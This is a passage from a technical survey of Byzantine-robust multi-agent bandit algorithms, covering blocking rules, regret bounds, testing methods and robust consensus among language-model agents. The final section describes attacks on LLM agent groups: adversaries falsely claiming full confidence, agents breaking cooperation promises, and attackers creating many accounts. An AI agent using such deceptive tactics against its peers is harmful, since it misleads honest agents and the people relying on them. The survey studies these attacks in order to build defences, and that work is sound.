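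These constants also weaken the theorem's regret bound. At 3,600 neighbours, the proof's bound for a suboptimal arm is about 1,100/Δ, compared with 74/Δ for UCB1. For a gap of Δ = 0.1, the bound is 11,000, but pulling the worse arm in every round would give a regret of only 1,000. The bound is larger with fewer neighbours, and the lemma fails with more, so in this example the proof does not show that cooperating is better than learning alone for any number of neighbours.

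The smaller λ in the experiments improves this in practice, but it also makes the liars' shift matter in much smaller networks. With that λ, agents in the same two-arm example make far fewer pulls per epoch, and the shift reaches the allowed error in a fully connected network of about 35 agents. The algorithm probably does not fail at that size, because it never drops an arm and the shift shrinks as epochs get longer. More likely, the benefit of extra neighbours levels off. Widening the allowed error by a term proportional to α might repair the proof and give a bound with α² + 1/v in place of 1/v, similar to the earlier result for a server.

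Zhu and colleagues also apply a concentration inequality as if the weights did not depend on the reports, but this error matters less for their algorithm. Their exploration bonus is always at least half the bonus for an agent on its own. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, this minimum is more than four standard deviations of an honest average after 10,000 rounds. When a fifth of a large neighbourhood lies, trimming shifts the estimate by about 0.4 of these standard deviations, which is well within the bonus. The proof needs correcting, but its conclusion that agents do about as well as UCB1 is plausible.

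The page for Hu and colleagues' paper in the AAAI conference proceedings, which published it on 14 March 2026, shows no correction.

### Making liars tell everyone the same thing

Agents could keep a shared record of all reports to stop Byzantine agents from sending different reports to different agents. Each agent signs its report digitally, and the network accepts only one report per agent in each epoch. A Byzantine agent that relays another agent's report can withhold it but cannot alter it without invalidating the signature, so honest agents could safely use reports from beyond their immediate neighbours.

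*Decentralized Blockchain-based Robust Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit*, by Mengfan Xu and Diego Klabjan (2024), applies this idea to bandits. A randomly selected pool of agents, called validators, checks the reports and uses digital signatures to agree on what enters the record. Honest agents then choose arms with a version of the UCB rule, and their regret is of order log T. The scheme assumes that all agents face the same reward distributions, that validators can reach every participant, and that agents receive their rewards only when the process passes the system's security check. The last assumption may suit a platform that distributes rewards itself, but it doesn't fit a robot, which sees the result of its action immediately.

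The validators also have to be reliable. If a fifth of a large population is Byzantine, at least half of a random pool of ten validators will be Byzantine about 3% of the time. With a pool of 30, the chance falls to about one in 4,000 per draw, so it could still happen during a long run with frequent draws.

A shared record can still contain false reports. The dishonest agents in the earlier argument for unavoidable regret can send everyone the same false data, so signatures would not prevent regret of order α²/Δ. Since validators must be able to reach every agent, the scheme also gives up much of what distinguishes a peer network from a server, although no single machine has to be trustworthy.

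## Peer networks that share only recommendations

When peers share reward estimates, each agent needs an honest majority among its neighbours to filter out false ones. Agents that share only the name of the arm they think best don't need this majority, because the receiver judges the arm by its own rewards. Suppose an agent runs UCB1 for 10,000 rounds and a neighbour recommends an arm with a gap of 0.5. Testing the arm adds at most about 150 to the agent's expected regret, compared with 5,000 if it pulled the arm in every round. This limit is the same whether one neighbour or ninety recommend the arm, so honest agents can be in the minority. But Byzantine agents can recommend many different bad arms, and the receiver has to test each one.

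### Delegating to another user

*Competitive Collaborative Learning* (Awerbuch and Kleinberg, 2005) studies this problem for a community of users who repeatedly choose among the same products or resources. The quality of a resource may change over time. A constant fraction of the users are honest, and the rest may behave in any way. The abstract of a talk on the work, with the same title, gives the example of an eBay seller who boosts their reputation with the help of a shill. Honest users can have different tastes, but they fall into coalitions whose members would get the same expected quality from the same resource at the same time.

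*Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) outlines the method, in which each user learns either a good arm or one other user to whom it delegates its choice. That other user may delegate in turn. A user who delegates to a liar can tell from its own poor rewards. Each user needs to find only one reliable user with similar tastes. If a fifth of the community qualifies, a random sample of 20 users includes at least one 99% of the time, however large the community is.

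Awerbuch and Kleinberg prove that the average regret per honest user falls to an arbitrarily small constant in polylogarithmic time, meaning time bounded by some power of the logarithm of the problem's size. According to the talk abstract, earlier methods took linear time. For a problem of size one million, the square of the base-2 logarithm is about 400. A small constant average still allows total regret to grow with T, since an average of 0.01 per round adds up to 1,000 over 100,000 rounds. The users also communicate in every round. Later work assumes that each arm's mean reward is fixed, which makes logarithmic regret possible with far fewer messages.

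### Fixed sets, recommendations and blocking

Vial and colleagues consider h honest and f Byzantine agents who face the same K arms and can all contact one another. Each honest agent's active arms are a fixed set of about K/h arms, which it never drops, and two temporary arms, which it chooses arbitrarily at the start.

The agents communicate at the end of each phase. With the settings used in the experiments, phase j ends in round j², so it lasts 2j − 1 rounds. In phase j, an honest agent does the following:

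1. It follows the UCB rule, but pulls only its active arms.
2. At the end of the phase, it takes the arm it pulled most during the phase as its best arm.
3. It checks the recommendation it received at the end of the previous phase. If that arm is not its best arm now, it blocks the sender until the end of phase j².
4. It picks an agent at random from those it is not blocking, and asks for a recommendation. An honest agent names its own best arm, and a Byzantine agent can name any arm.
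5. If the recommended arm is not already active, it replaces whichever temporary arm the agent pulled less in this phase.

Suppose there are 100 arms and 25 honest agents, so each agent has four fixed arms. One agent also has two temporary arms, 17 and 42, and has pulled arm 42 more often. If another agent recommends arm 63 to it, arm 63 replaces arm 17. The agent still has only six active arms, whereas alone it would have to explore all 100.

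If some honest agent has the best arm in its fixed set, that agent eventually identifies it and recommends it to others. Once the best arm has reached every honest agent, each one pulls it most of the time and explores only its fixed arms and one remaining temporary arm. The agents need little communication, since 100,000 rounds contain only 316 phases and naming one of 100 arms takes seven bits.

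### Why one Byzantine agent is enough without blocking

Suppose the 25 honest agents skip step 3 and one Byzantine agent joins them. Each honest agent then asks the Byzantine agent for advice in about one phase out of 25. The Byzantine agent can recommend a different bad arm each time, and the honest agent must pull that arm on the order of log T/Δ² times to reject it.

After 10 million rounds, or 3,162 phases, each honest agent will have received about 126 false recommendations, enough to cover every bad arm outside its fixed set. The agent will then have explored all K arms, as it would have done alone. This explains the regret of order K log T/Δ mentioned earlier for the version without blocking. The damage takes time, however, because each honest agent receives only about 13 false recommendations in the first 100,000 rounds.

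Blocking makes false recommendations increasingly rare. Suppose a Byzantine agent recommends a bad arm at the end of phase 1 and the receiver blocks the agent at the end of phase 2. The block lasts until the end of phase 4, so the agent can make its next false recommendation at the end of phase 5. If every false recommendation leads to a block, the next two can come no earlier than phases 37 and 1,445. Phase 1,445 ends after about 2.1 million rounds, so the agent can make only three false recommendations to the same receiver in 100,000 rounds.

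### Where the regret bound comes from

The regret of an honest agent has three parts:

1. Before the best arm has spread to all honest agents, an agent may lose something in every round. The expected length of this stage does not depend on T, so it adds a constant to the regret.
2. Between that stage and round T^(1/K), the agent might still explore every arm. But its regret is then at most of order K log(T^(1/K))/Δ, which equals log T/Δ.
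3. In the remaining rounds, honest agents recommend only the best arm. The agent explores its K/h fixed arms, which adds order (K/h) log T/Δ, and any arms that Byzantine agents recommend.

Each Byzantine agent adds regret of only order log T/Δ in the third part, even though it can recommend several arms. A block that starts in phase j lasts until phase j², so the logarithm of the round number at least doubles between the agent's false recommendations. Testing a bad arm adds regret of at most order log t/Δ by round t. If each bad arm stays active until the same agent's next one replaces it, the regret from each arm, counting back from round T, is at most log T/Δ, half of that, a quarter of that and so on. The total is at most 2 log T/Δ, ignoring constants.

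With f Byzantine agents, the regret per honest agent is therefore of order

(f + K/h) log T/Δ,

plus the constant from the first stage. Learning alone has regret of order K log T/Δ, so sharing recommendations is better when f is less than K(1 − 1/h). With 100 arms and 25 honest agents, this means fewer than 96 Byzantine agents. With ten Byzantine agents, f + K/h is 14, compared with K = 100 for an agent on its own.

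The constants in the proof reduce this advantage. If all gaps are equal, the part of the bound that grows with T is proportional to 3(f + 2) + K/h + 1 for the group and K − 1 for an agent on its own. With 25 honest agents and ten Byzantine ones, these values are 41 and 99. The group's value is still slightly lower with 29 Byzantine agents, who outnumber the honest ones, but it is higher with 30.

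With more arms, the benefit persists at higher numbers of Byzantine agents. With 1,000 arms, 25 honest agents and 100 Byzantine ones, the values are 347 and 999, so there is still a benefit even though 80% of the agents are Byzantine. A server that gives everyone the same instruction could not guarantee any benefit here, because the Byzantine share exceeds the one-half limit.

The constant from the first stage can be very large. According to *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs*, a 2022 sequel by the same three authors, it scales as 1/Δ⁸ with the settings above, where Δ is the smallest gap. For Δ = 0.1, this factor alone is 100 million. The bound is therefore informative for very long runs, but not for a run of 100,000 rounds.

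### Choosing the size of the fixed sets

The algorithm does not need to know α, because it never combines reports and so does not have to widen its confidence intervals. But the designer still needs a rough lower bound on the number of honest agents to choose the size of the fixed sets. The regret bound assumes that at least one honest agent has the best arm in its fixed set. Otherwise, the honest agents may discard the best arm permanently and have linear regret.

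Dividing the arms among all the agents would not ensure that an honest agent has the best arm, since some arms would go to Byzantine agents. Each agent can instead draw its fixed set at random. But if 25 honest agents each draw four of 100 arms, there is a 36% chance that none of them draws the best one. The simulations avoid this by redrawing the sets until an honest agent has the best arm. To reduce the chance below 1%, each agent needs 17 fixed arms. With ten Byzantine agents, this raises the value of 41 above to 54, which is still well below 99. If only ten agents are honest, the chance of missing the best arm with 17 fixed arms each rises to 16%.

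On a review site, each fixed set could be the restaurants that one honest diner already knows. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* suggests treating these restaurants as the only arms. The aim is then to find the best restaurant that at least one honest diner knows, so the assumption holds automatically.

### How honest agents block one another

Blocking can also stop good advice. Early in a run, an honest agent may recommend a poor arm because it has not yet found a better one, and the receiver then blocks that agent. This does little lasting harm if all agents can contact one another, because the agent that first finds the best arm can recommend it to each of the others directly. In a sparser network, the recommendation has to pass through intermediaries, and a block between two honest agents may cut the only path.

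The sequel shows how badly this can go when the honest agents are arranged in a line. Each can contact its neighbors in the line and a single Byzantine agent. With six honest agents there are six arms, and the rewards have no noise. Arm 1 always gives 1, arm 2 gives about 0.93, arm 3 gives about 0.87, and the other three give 0. Agents 4, 5 and 6 initially know only the three arms that give 0.

The failure unfolds as follows:

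1. For the first 255 phases, agent 4 happens to ask only the Byzantine agent for advice. The Byzantine agent recommends an arm that agent 4 is about to pull most anyway, so agent 4 does not block it. No news of arms 1 to 3 reaches agents 4, 5 and 6.
2. In phase 256, the Byzantine agent recommends arm 3 to agent 5. This is a real improvement for agent 5.
3. In phase 257, agent 5 asks agent 4, which honestly recommends a worthless arm. In phase 258, agent 5 pulls arm 3 most, so it blocks agent 4 until phase 258², or 66,564. Agents 5 and 6 can no longer hear from the rest of the line.
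4. As this block ends, the Byzantine agent recommends arm 2 to agent 6. Agent 6 then asks agent 5, which knows nothing better than arm 3.
5. Agent 6 pulls arm 2 most and blocks agent 5 until phase 66,566², or about 4.4 billion. That phase ends after about 2 × 10¹⁹ rounds.

Until then, agent 6 cannot learn about arm 1, and it loses at least 1/15 per round. The Byzantine agent causes this delay by giving good advice at the right moment, which makes honest neighbours' advice look bad by comparison. Each additional pair of agents in the line adds another block, and a block that begins in phase j ends at roughly phase j². The delay therefore grows doubly exponentially with the number of agents. During this time, the last agent's expected regret is at least of order T/log⁷ T, which is nearly linear.

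The order notation hides a very small constant. Agent 4 has three neighbours, and the proof requires it to choose the Byzantine one 255 times in a row, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹²². The theorem shows that the original blocking rule cannot have a good guarantee on every connected network, but not that this failure is likely. The simulations below are better evidence that mistaken blocking matters in practice.

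### A more cautious blocking rule

*Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* repairs the algorithm by changing step 3. An agent now blocks a neighbour only if both of these conditions hold:

- The agent has pulled the recommended arm no more than a certain number of times in total. This threshold rises from phase to phase.
- The agent's own best arm has stayed the same for some time. This period also gets longer as the run continues.

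In the line example, agent 5 has only just switched to arm 3 when it tests agent 4's recommendation. The second condition fails, so agent 5 does not block agent 4 and can ask it again later.

The proof shows that honest agents eventually stop blocking one another. Suppose agent A has had the same best arm for a long time. Its honest neighbour B will probably have asked A for advice in that time and received that arm. B's own best arm is then at least nearly as good, so when B recommends an arm to A, A pulls it often enough to avoid blocking B. The best arm can then spread through the network as each agent asks one neighbour at a time.

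The resulting regret for an honest agent with b Byzantine neighbours is of order (b + K/h) log T/Δ, plus a constant. Byzantine agents elsewhere in the network do not affect the part that grows with T. Once the best arm has spread, honest neighbours recommend only that arm, so false recommendations reach only the direct neighbours of Byzantine agents. With 100 arms, four of them fixed for each agent, and equal gaps, this part of the bound is proportional to 5 for an agent with no Byzantine neighbours, 14 for an agent with one and 20 for an agent with three, compared with 99 for an agent on its own.

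The large constant again limits what the bound shows. Its dependence on the smallest gap Δ improves from 1/Δ⁸ to 1/Δ⁴, but it also includes a term of order (K/Δ)². With K = 100 arms and Δ = 0.1, (K/Δ)² is 1 million.

The theorem's settings are also too conservative to be useful. With the suggested exponents, 100 arms and four fixed arms, the threshold in the first condition is j^(1/3)/40,000 pulls in phase j, which stays below one until phase 64 trillion. After the first few phases, an agent will have pulled any recommended arm at least once, so the agent would not block anyone in a realistic run.

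The simulations use a threshold of j^1.5 pulls and require the best arm to have been the same for about log j phases. An agent can pull a new arm at most 2j − 1 times in phase j, which is below j^1.5 from phase 3 onwards. An arm that the agent has not tried before therefore always falls below the threshold, and only the requirement on the best arm prevents mistaken blocking.

### What the experiments found

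The main simulations in both papers use 25 honest agents, 10 Byzantine agents and 100 arms. The two best arms have mean rewards of 0.95 and 0.85, and the rest have random means below 0.85. In the simpler attack, Byzantine agents recommend bad arms at random. In the other attack, they recommend whichever inactive bad arm the receiver has pulled least. That arm has a wide confidence interval, so the receiver may pull it often enough in the next phase to discard a better arm.

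The sequel repeats the simulations that Vial and colleagues ran with all agents able to contact one another. In these simulations, the original blocking rule had lower regret than both the version without blocking and agents learning alone. The pattern was similar with 15 Byzantine agents and mean rewards from MovieLens, a set of film ratings.

The sequel also extends these experiments to random networks in which each possible link exists with probability p. An honest agent has ten Byzantine neighbours when p = 1, and on average five when p = 1/2 and 2.5 when p = 1/4. Each result covers 100 runs. The original blocking rule performed worse as links became sparser, even though agents had fewer Byzantine neighbours. At p = 1/2 it could do worse than the version without blocking, and at p = 1/4 it could do worse than agents learning alone. Its results also varied much more from run to run than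 those of the other methods.

The cautious rule had lower regret than both of these alternatives at every value of p, and it improved as p fell. The original rule did better than the cautious one only at p = 1, and under the second attack that difference was not statistically significant. In a third set of attacks, Byzantine agents recommended the second-best arm to agents that did not have the best one, and bad arms to those that did. At p = 1/2, the cautious rule had less than half the regret of the original rule.

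These results suggest using the original rule only where every agent can contact every other. The sequel's experiments do not test whether honest agents can benefit when they are in the minority, because every experiment has 25 honest agents and 10 or 15 Byzantine ones.

### Recommendations or estimates?

Sharing estimates suits large groups with a small fraction of Byzantine agents better, because the harm under robust aggregation depends on that fraction, while the harm under recommendations depends on the number of Byzantine agents. The table compares the two for 100 arms when a fifth of the agents are Byzantine. Entries are multiples of log T/Δ and omit constants, so small differences mean little. An agent on its own would have a value of 100. The second column uses the earlier formula for a server and fixed gaps, K(α² + 1/M).

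| Agents | Estimates shared through a server | Recommendations, all agents linked | Recommendations, ten neighbours each, two of them Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 15 | – |
| 100 | 5 | 21 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 100 | 3 |

In a network of 1,000 linked agents, 200 of them Byzantine, the Byzantine agents can recommend every bad arm, so sharing recommendations has no benefit. An attacker who can easily create accounts could exploit this. Limiting each agent to a few neighbours prevents the problem, whereas agents that average estimates usually benefit from having more neighbours.

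But limiting the number of neighbours also slows the spread of the best arm. In a line of 100 honest agents, a recommendation of the best arm takes about 200 phases, or 40,000 rounds, to travel from one end to the other, because most agents contact the neighbour that already has it only half the time. This is true even if every agent identifies the best arm as soon as it tries it. A server could send the recommendation to all the agents at once.

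Recommendations are also of little use when there are few arms. A thousand honest agents that pool their estimates can compare two arms after a few pulls each. If they share only recommendations, each agent still has to test the arms itself. With three arms, one fixed arm and two temporary ones make up the whole set, so the algorithm offers no benefit over learning alone.

The main advantages of recommendations are that they can help even when most agents lie and that the designer does not need a limit on α. Extra Byzantine neighbours give an agent more arms to test, but they cannot change what it observes.

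However, an agent that shares only recommendations can do worse than one learning alone if it loses contact with honest agents. Suppose all of an agent's neighbours are Byzantine and the best arm is not in its fixed set. If they never recommend that arm, the agent may never try it, in which case its regret grows linearly. Resilient Decentralized UCB avoids this problem because each agent can use its own data for all K arms. The guarantees for sharing recommendations require the honest agents to be connected to one another without going through Byzantine agents. A designer could relax this requirement by having agents occasionally try arms outside their active sets, but this would add exploration.

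Differences in taste are another risk, because both papers on blocking assume that an arm has the same mean reward for every agent. Two honest diners with different tastes may block each other, but the only harm to each is a few disappointing meals and the loss of one source of recommendations.

Sharing data can also work when most users are dishonest, provided each user learns whom to trust. Christiano gives an algorithm for a related problem in which a user sees how well every option would have done, not just the one it chose. Users post these results on a public board, and for each option the algorithm learns which users should follow it. If a constant fraction of users are honest and have similar tastes, regret per honest user over k decisions is of order √(k(log K/h + 1)), where K is the number of options and h the number of honest users, compared with √(k log K) for a user learning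 alone. With a million options and many honest users, this is about 3.7 times lower, ignoring constants. The analysis does not cover bandits, where each user sees only the reward of the arm it pulled.

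## Testing the system and checking its assumptions

Many regret bounds for these algorithms have constants too large to predict how a system of ordinary size will perform, and a few have faulty proofs. Designers therefore have to measure regret in simulation, where they know each arm's true mean reward and choose which agents send false reports.

### What to compare the system with

The tester should run the robust system alongside three others on the same arms:

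- Agents learning alone. If the robust system has higher regret than they do, cooperation is doing harm.
- A server that takes plain averages. If it copes with an attack, the attack may have been too weak to test anything.
- An oracle that knows which agents are lying and averages only the honest reports. The difference between its regret and the robust system's is the cost of not knowing who lies.

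A run of the robust system without liars shows what its precautions cost when nobody attacks.

The average over honest agents can hide failures. In a peer network of 1,000 agents, one honest agent stuck on a bad arm hardly changes the average, so the tester should also plot the worst honest agent. Detecting rare failures requires many runs. If a system permanently drops the best arm in 2% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 50 runs will include no failures.

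A test also covers only the attacks that the tester thought of. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) studies teams in which an attacker overrides some members' actions. It divides worst-case regret into the regret under the attack that took place and the response gap, which measures how far that attack was from the worst possible one. Because the response gap is never negative, a simulation can prove that a system is unsafe but not that it is safe.

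### Five attacks and their regret curves

The mildest attack uses Hu and colleagues' random biases, which range from 0 to 1. In a large group these biases mostly cancel out. With 20 liars among 100 agents, they typically change the difference between two plain averages by about 0.02. A robust system's curve should stay close to its curve without liars. If it rises in a straight line, the likely cause is a programming error or neighbourhoods so small that a single liar's biases matter.

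In a reversed-ranking attack, the Byzantine agents report high values for bad arms and low values for good ones. If the attack works, the regret curve becomes a straight line early in the run. Its slope equals the gap of the arm the honest agents are stuck on, so the tester can tell which arm that is. The tester should also try reversing only the two best arms.

Liars can also inflate their pull counts, which shrinks the confidence intervals too early if the server accepts those counts. If 20 liars each claim a million pulls, the server's confidence width falls to about 0.0002 in the first phase, and it immediately drops all but one arm. The regret curves from different runs then all become straight lines at the same early point. The tester should also have liars claim very few pulls or send nothing. If this stalls the server, regret keeps rising at the rate of the initial exploration.

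A small coordinated shift is harder to detect. All the liars move their reports in the same direction, but by no more than ordinary noise would. A system with a suitable confidence width tolerates this but takes longer to drop bad arms, so the regret curve keeps its early slope for longer. If the width is too narrow, some runs look normal while in others regret grows linearly.

Finally, liars may report truthfully until the system trusts them. This works best against systems that give more weight to agents with good records. The regret curve flattens as if learning had finished, then turns upwards when the lying starts. The tester should start the lying at different times in different runs and continue each run well beyond that point. Against an elimination algorithm, the lying must start before only one arm is left. For language-model agents, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and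 Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions or wait for a trigger.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 agents, 20 of them Byzantine, choose between two arms for 10,000 rounds. Arm A has a mean reward of 0.6 and arm B has a mean of 0.5, and rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each agent pulls each remaining arm once in the first phase and four times as often in each phase after that. The server uses only the current phase's rewards, and drops an arm if its estimated mean is more than two confidence widths below the other's. Every width allows two standard errors for chance.

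In the first attack, the liars report a value for A one standard deviation below its true mean and a value for B one standard deviation above its true mean, where the standard deviation is that of an honest report. About a third of honest reports are further from the mean than this, so no single false report looks suspicious. In the second attack, the liars always report 0 for A and 1 for B. The table gives the approximate expected regret per honest agent, calculated from the normal distribution.

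| System | Small coordinated shift | Reports of 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Median, with a width that allows for 20 liars | 31 | 31 |
| Agents learning alone | 115 | 115 |
| Plain average | 60 | 1,000 |
| Median, with no allowance for liars | 440 | 440 |

Plain averaging fails in every run under the cruder attack, but a tester who tried only the small shift might conclude that it is better than learning alone. The median has the same regret under both attacks because it does not depend on how extreme the false reports are. An attack that is weak against one rule can be strong against another, so testers need to design attacks for each rule.

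In about 43% of runs, the unprotected median drops arm A and regret ends up near 1,000. In the rest, regret is about 8, which is lower than with the protected median. The average regret of 440 is therefore not close to the result of any actual run. A tester who looked at a typical run would choose the unsafe version, so plotting the runs separately is important.

Without liars, the protected median has regret of about 8.5. The attack usually delays B's elimination by one phase, which raises regret to 31.

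### Guessing α too low or too high

The server in this example was given the correct number of liars, 20. In practice the designer has to guess this number. The next table shows the results under the small coordinated shift when the server uses the median but allows for a different number of liars.

| Liars the server allows for (true number 20) | Runs in which it drops the best arm | Average regret |
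|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 440 |
| 10 | 3.5% | 50 |
| 20 | Under 0.01% | 31 |
| 30 | Under 0.01% | 34 |
| 40 | Under 0.01% | 112 |

Allowing for too many liars slows every run, but allowing for too few occasionally makes a run fail disastrously. Here, allowing for 30 adds almost no delay, because the server usually drops B in the same phase as before. Allowing for 40 removes nearly all the benefit of cooperation.

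The median does not depend on the guessed number of Byzantine clients, but other rules do. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies rules designed to withstand f̂ Byzantine clients when the true number is f. It compares the squared distance between a rule's result and the average of the honest reports with the average squared distance of the honest reports from that average.

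If f̂ is below f, this ratio can be arbitrarily large. For example, if 11 of 100 agents report −1,000 and a trimmed mean allows for only ten false reports at each end, the remaining false report shifts the result by about −12.5.

If f̂ is at least f, the ratio can be bounded, but no rule can guarantee a bound below f̂/(n − f − f̂), where n is the number of clients. With 100 clients and ten liars, this value is 0.125 for f̂ = 10, 0.5 for f̂ = 30 and 0.8 for f̂ = 40. Chen, Zhang and Huang also construct a rule that guarantees a bound within a factor of 84 of this value. It replaces each report with the average of the n − f̂ reports nearest to it, then picks the new value closest overall to its own nearest neighbours.

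Guarding against dishonest clients can add error even when every client is honest. Suppose 80 of 100 clients report 0, the other 20 report 1, and the server uses a rule designed to tolerate 20 dishonest clients. The rule must return 0 because the 80 clients that agree might be the only honest ones. If all 100 are honest, the correct average is 0.2, so the squared error is 0.04. The reports' average squared distance from 0.2 is 0.16, so the ratio is 0.25, which equals the bound for f = 0.

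These results hold for any set of reported numbers or vectors, so they apply to bandit agents' average rewards. The paper's other theorems are about training a shared model by gradient descent and do not carry over directly. In training, clients with different data keep disagreeing, so the error from overestimating f never disappears. When bandit agents face the same mean rewards, the averages they report get closer together as they pull more, so overestimating f only delays their learning. If the agents' mean rewards differ, the error is permanent, as it is in training.

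The paper's experiments show the same asymmetry. Sixteen clients trained an image classifier, and the server used a trimmed mean. With four Byzantine clients, accuracy was 11% to 26% when the server allowed for three and 55% to 76% when it allowed for four, depending on how much the clients' data differed. When all clients were honest, allowing for seven Byzantine clients instead of none lowered accuracy from 66% to 43% if the clients' data differed greatly, but only from 80% to 78% if their data were similar.

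A test that gives the system the true value of α leaves out an important source of error. *BARD-MARL* (2026), for example, tests methods for detecting compromised traffic signals when 10%, 20% or 30% of all signals are Byzantine. It gives the detectors the true fraction and leaves the choice of a threshold for real use to future work.

### When honest agents pass on corrupted rewards

Robust aggregation does not help if the honest agents' own observations are false. Ten robots that read the same tampered sensor will honestly report the same wrong average, and the median of their reports will be wrong too. Corrupted rewards raise the regret of agents that learn alone, but other agents' lies do not affect it, so the tester can use this regret to tell the two problems apart.

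*Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) studies how corrupted rewards spread through a group of honest agents. An adversary has a total corruption budget C across all M agents. Shi argues that the damage depends on what the agents share. If they broadcast every reward, each corrupted reward enters M separate estimates, and the bound on group regret contains a term of order MC. If they share totals and pull counts, or only recommendations, the term is of order C.

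The claimed difference between sharing rewards and sharing totals is doubtful. Suppose ten agents have each pulled an arm ten times, and the adversary changes one reward from 1 to 0. Everyone's average falls by 0.01 whether the agents exchange all 100 rewards or just totals and counts, so they should make the same choices either way.

The proof that the factor M is unavoidable also has a gap. It uses two arms that differ by C/(8T), and the adversary hides this difference every time an agent pulls the better arm. M agents can make up to MT such pulls, for which the adversary would need MC/8 of corruption on average. With more than eight agents, this can exceed its budget of C.

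Shi also ran simulations with 5, 10 and 20 agents. When agents shared every reward, regret rose roughly M times as fast with C. This may be because the algorithm's confidence widths include an allowance for corruption that is M times as large in that case.

Sharing only recommendations keeps corrupted rewards out of other agents' averages, but agents can still receive bad advice. If corruption affects a constant share of all rewards, the group needs some observations that the adversary cannot corrupt, such as readings from a second, secure sensor. Shi proves that with enough of these verified observations, regret no longer depends on C. In the simulations, regret fell sharply once the number of verified observations passed a threshold.

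However, the number of verified pulls required can be impractical. With 20 arms, five reward measures, a smallest gap of 0.1, ten agents, 10,000 rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the proof's margin of error requires about 17,000 verified pulls of each arm. This comes to about 340,000 pulls, more than three times the 100,000 that the agents make in total.

### Groups of language-model agents

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply ideas from Byzantine fault tolerance to groups of agents that run on large language models. The agents answer a question, exchange answers and try to agree on the best one. Each agent has to decide whether to believe its peers, as in Byzantine-robust bandit learning, although these are not bandit problems.

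Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, give more weight to more confident agents. One version of their method asks each agent how confident it is, and another estimates confidence from the model's internal activity. With six bad agents out of seven, the second version reached 100% accuracy in a fully connected network. This is consistent with the one-half limit because the confidence estimates provide information that the bad agents do not control. The test used only ten questions per task, chosen because strong models answered them well and weak models did not.

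*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of weighting with agents that falsely claimed complete confidence. In groups of four strong agents, two weak ones and one such adversary, the strong agents' accuracy on 100 mathematics problems fell from about 80% to between 41% and 50%.

Their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what agents claim about themselves. In each round, an agent does the following:

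1. It scores its neighbours' answers and its own.
2. Of the answers that score below its own, it discards the lowest, up to a fixed limit F.
3. It revises its answer after reading those that remain.

On the same problems, the strong agents' accuracy stayed between 77% and 80%.

This resembles a bandit agent that tests a recommended arm itself, and it is again useful to compare the results with those of agents working alone. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, cooperation helped smaller models, raising the strong agents' accuracy from 68% to between 71% and 72% and the weak agents' from about 43% to between 55% and 60%. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, cooperation lowered the strong agents' accuracy by between five and ten percentage points.

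In another test, four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversaries on problems from a mathematics competition. The honest agents answered every problem correctly before they communicated and 93% of the problems afterwards. The older method would have reduced their accuracy to 10%, but they would have done best by ignoring one another. Cooperation also requires more computation: seven agents make 91 model calls per question over six rounds, compared with seven calls if each agent answers alone.

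Lee and colleagues note that their experiments used only seven or nine agents, a single type of adversary and questions that agents answered in one turn. Their method also depends on how well an agent judges answers, so an overconfident agent can discard correct answers and keep its own mistake.

### Which bandit assumptions still hold

Bandit algorithms combine numerical reports whose errors shrink as agents collect more rewards. Language-model agents exchange text, but they can turn it into numbers. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), evaluator agents score each answer on five criteria and combine the scores with a geometric median. These scores are judgements rather than samples of a reward. Asking the same model again may average out random variation, but it cannot correct a mistake the model makes consistently.

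Assuming a shared reward is reasonable when a question has one correct answer, as in these experiments, but less reasonable for tasks such as writing or planning, where users may want different things.

Bandit algorithms also assume that honest agents keep following the prescribed algorithm, but language models may not. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) tested them in a game that gives the highest payoff only if every agent cooperates. When two agents always promised to cooperate and never did, cooperation among the others fell from 100% to 23% by the second round. It declined more gradually when the two agents broke their promises only sometimes.

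The assumption of fixed identities is another weak point. Jo and Park give every agent a cryptographic key for signing its messages. A signature shows which key produced a message, but not whether two keys belong to different people. If a server has 80 honest agents and allows for 20% liars, an attacker with 21 accounts exceeds the limit. Charging for accounts or checking who operates them makes this attack harder. The designer should also count operators instead of accounts when estimating α, since one dishonest operator can control many agents.

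The assumption that only a minority of agents are Byzantine may fail even without an attacker. Suppose ten agents each answer 10% of questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, a majority of six or more is wrong on about one question in 7,000. If all ten are copies of one model and make the same errors, they are all wrong on one question in ten, and no aggregation rule can correct those errors from the answers alone.

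Partial overlap between evaluators' errors also makes averaging less effective. If the errors of 100 evaluators have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as accurate as that of two independent evaluators. A tester can measure this correlation by giving the evaluators questions with known answers.

Using different models may reduce the overlap but does not guarantee independence. Jo and Park used eight honest evaluators based on models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Qwen family. On one question, their combined score was 83.0 for a wrong answer but only 80.4 and 55.6 for two of the correct answers. The system still chose correctly because another correct answer scored 88.2.

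The same example shows how disagreement among honest evaluators helps Byzantine ones. The system still chose a correct answer when Jo and Park added six Byzantine evaluators to the eight honest ones, but it chose a Byzantine agent's answer when they added seven. Those seven were still a minority of the 15 evaluators, but the geometric median can move a long way when nearly half the evaluators are Byzantine and the honest scores vary widely.

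### From simulation to a real system

The bandit experiments by Mitra, Demirel, Vial, Hu and their colleagues are all simulations. The language-model experiments use real models, but the researchers wrote the attacks themselves and tested them on small groups. None of these experiments involves an attacker who profits from success and can adapt to the defence.

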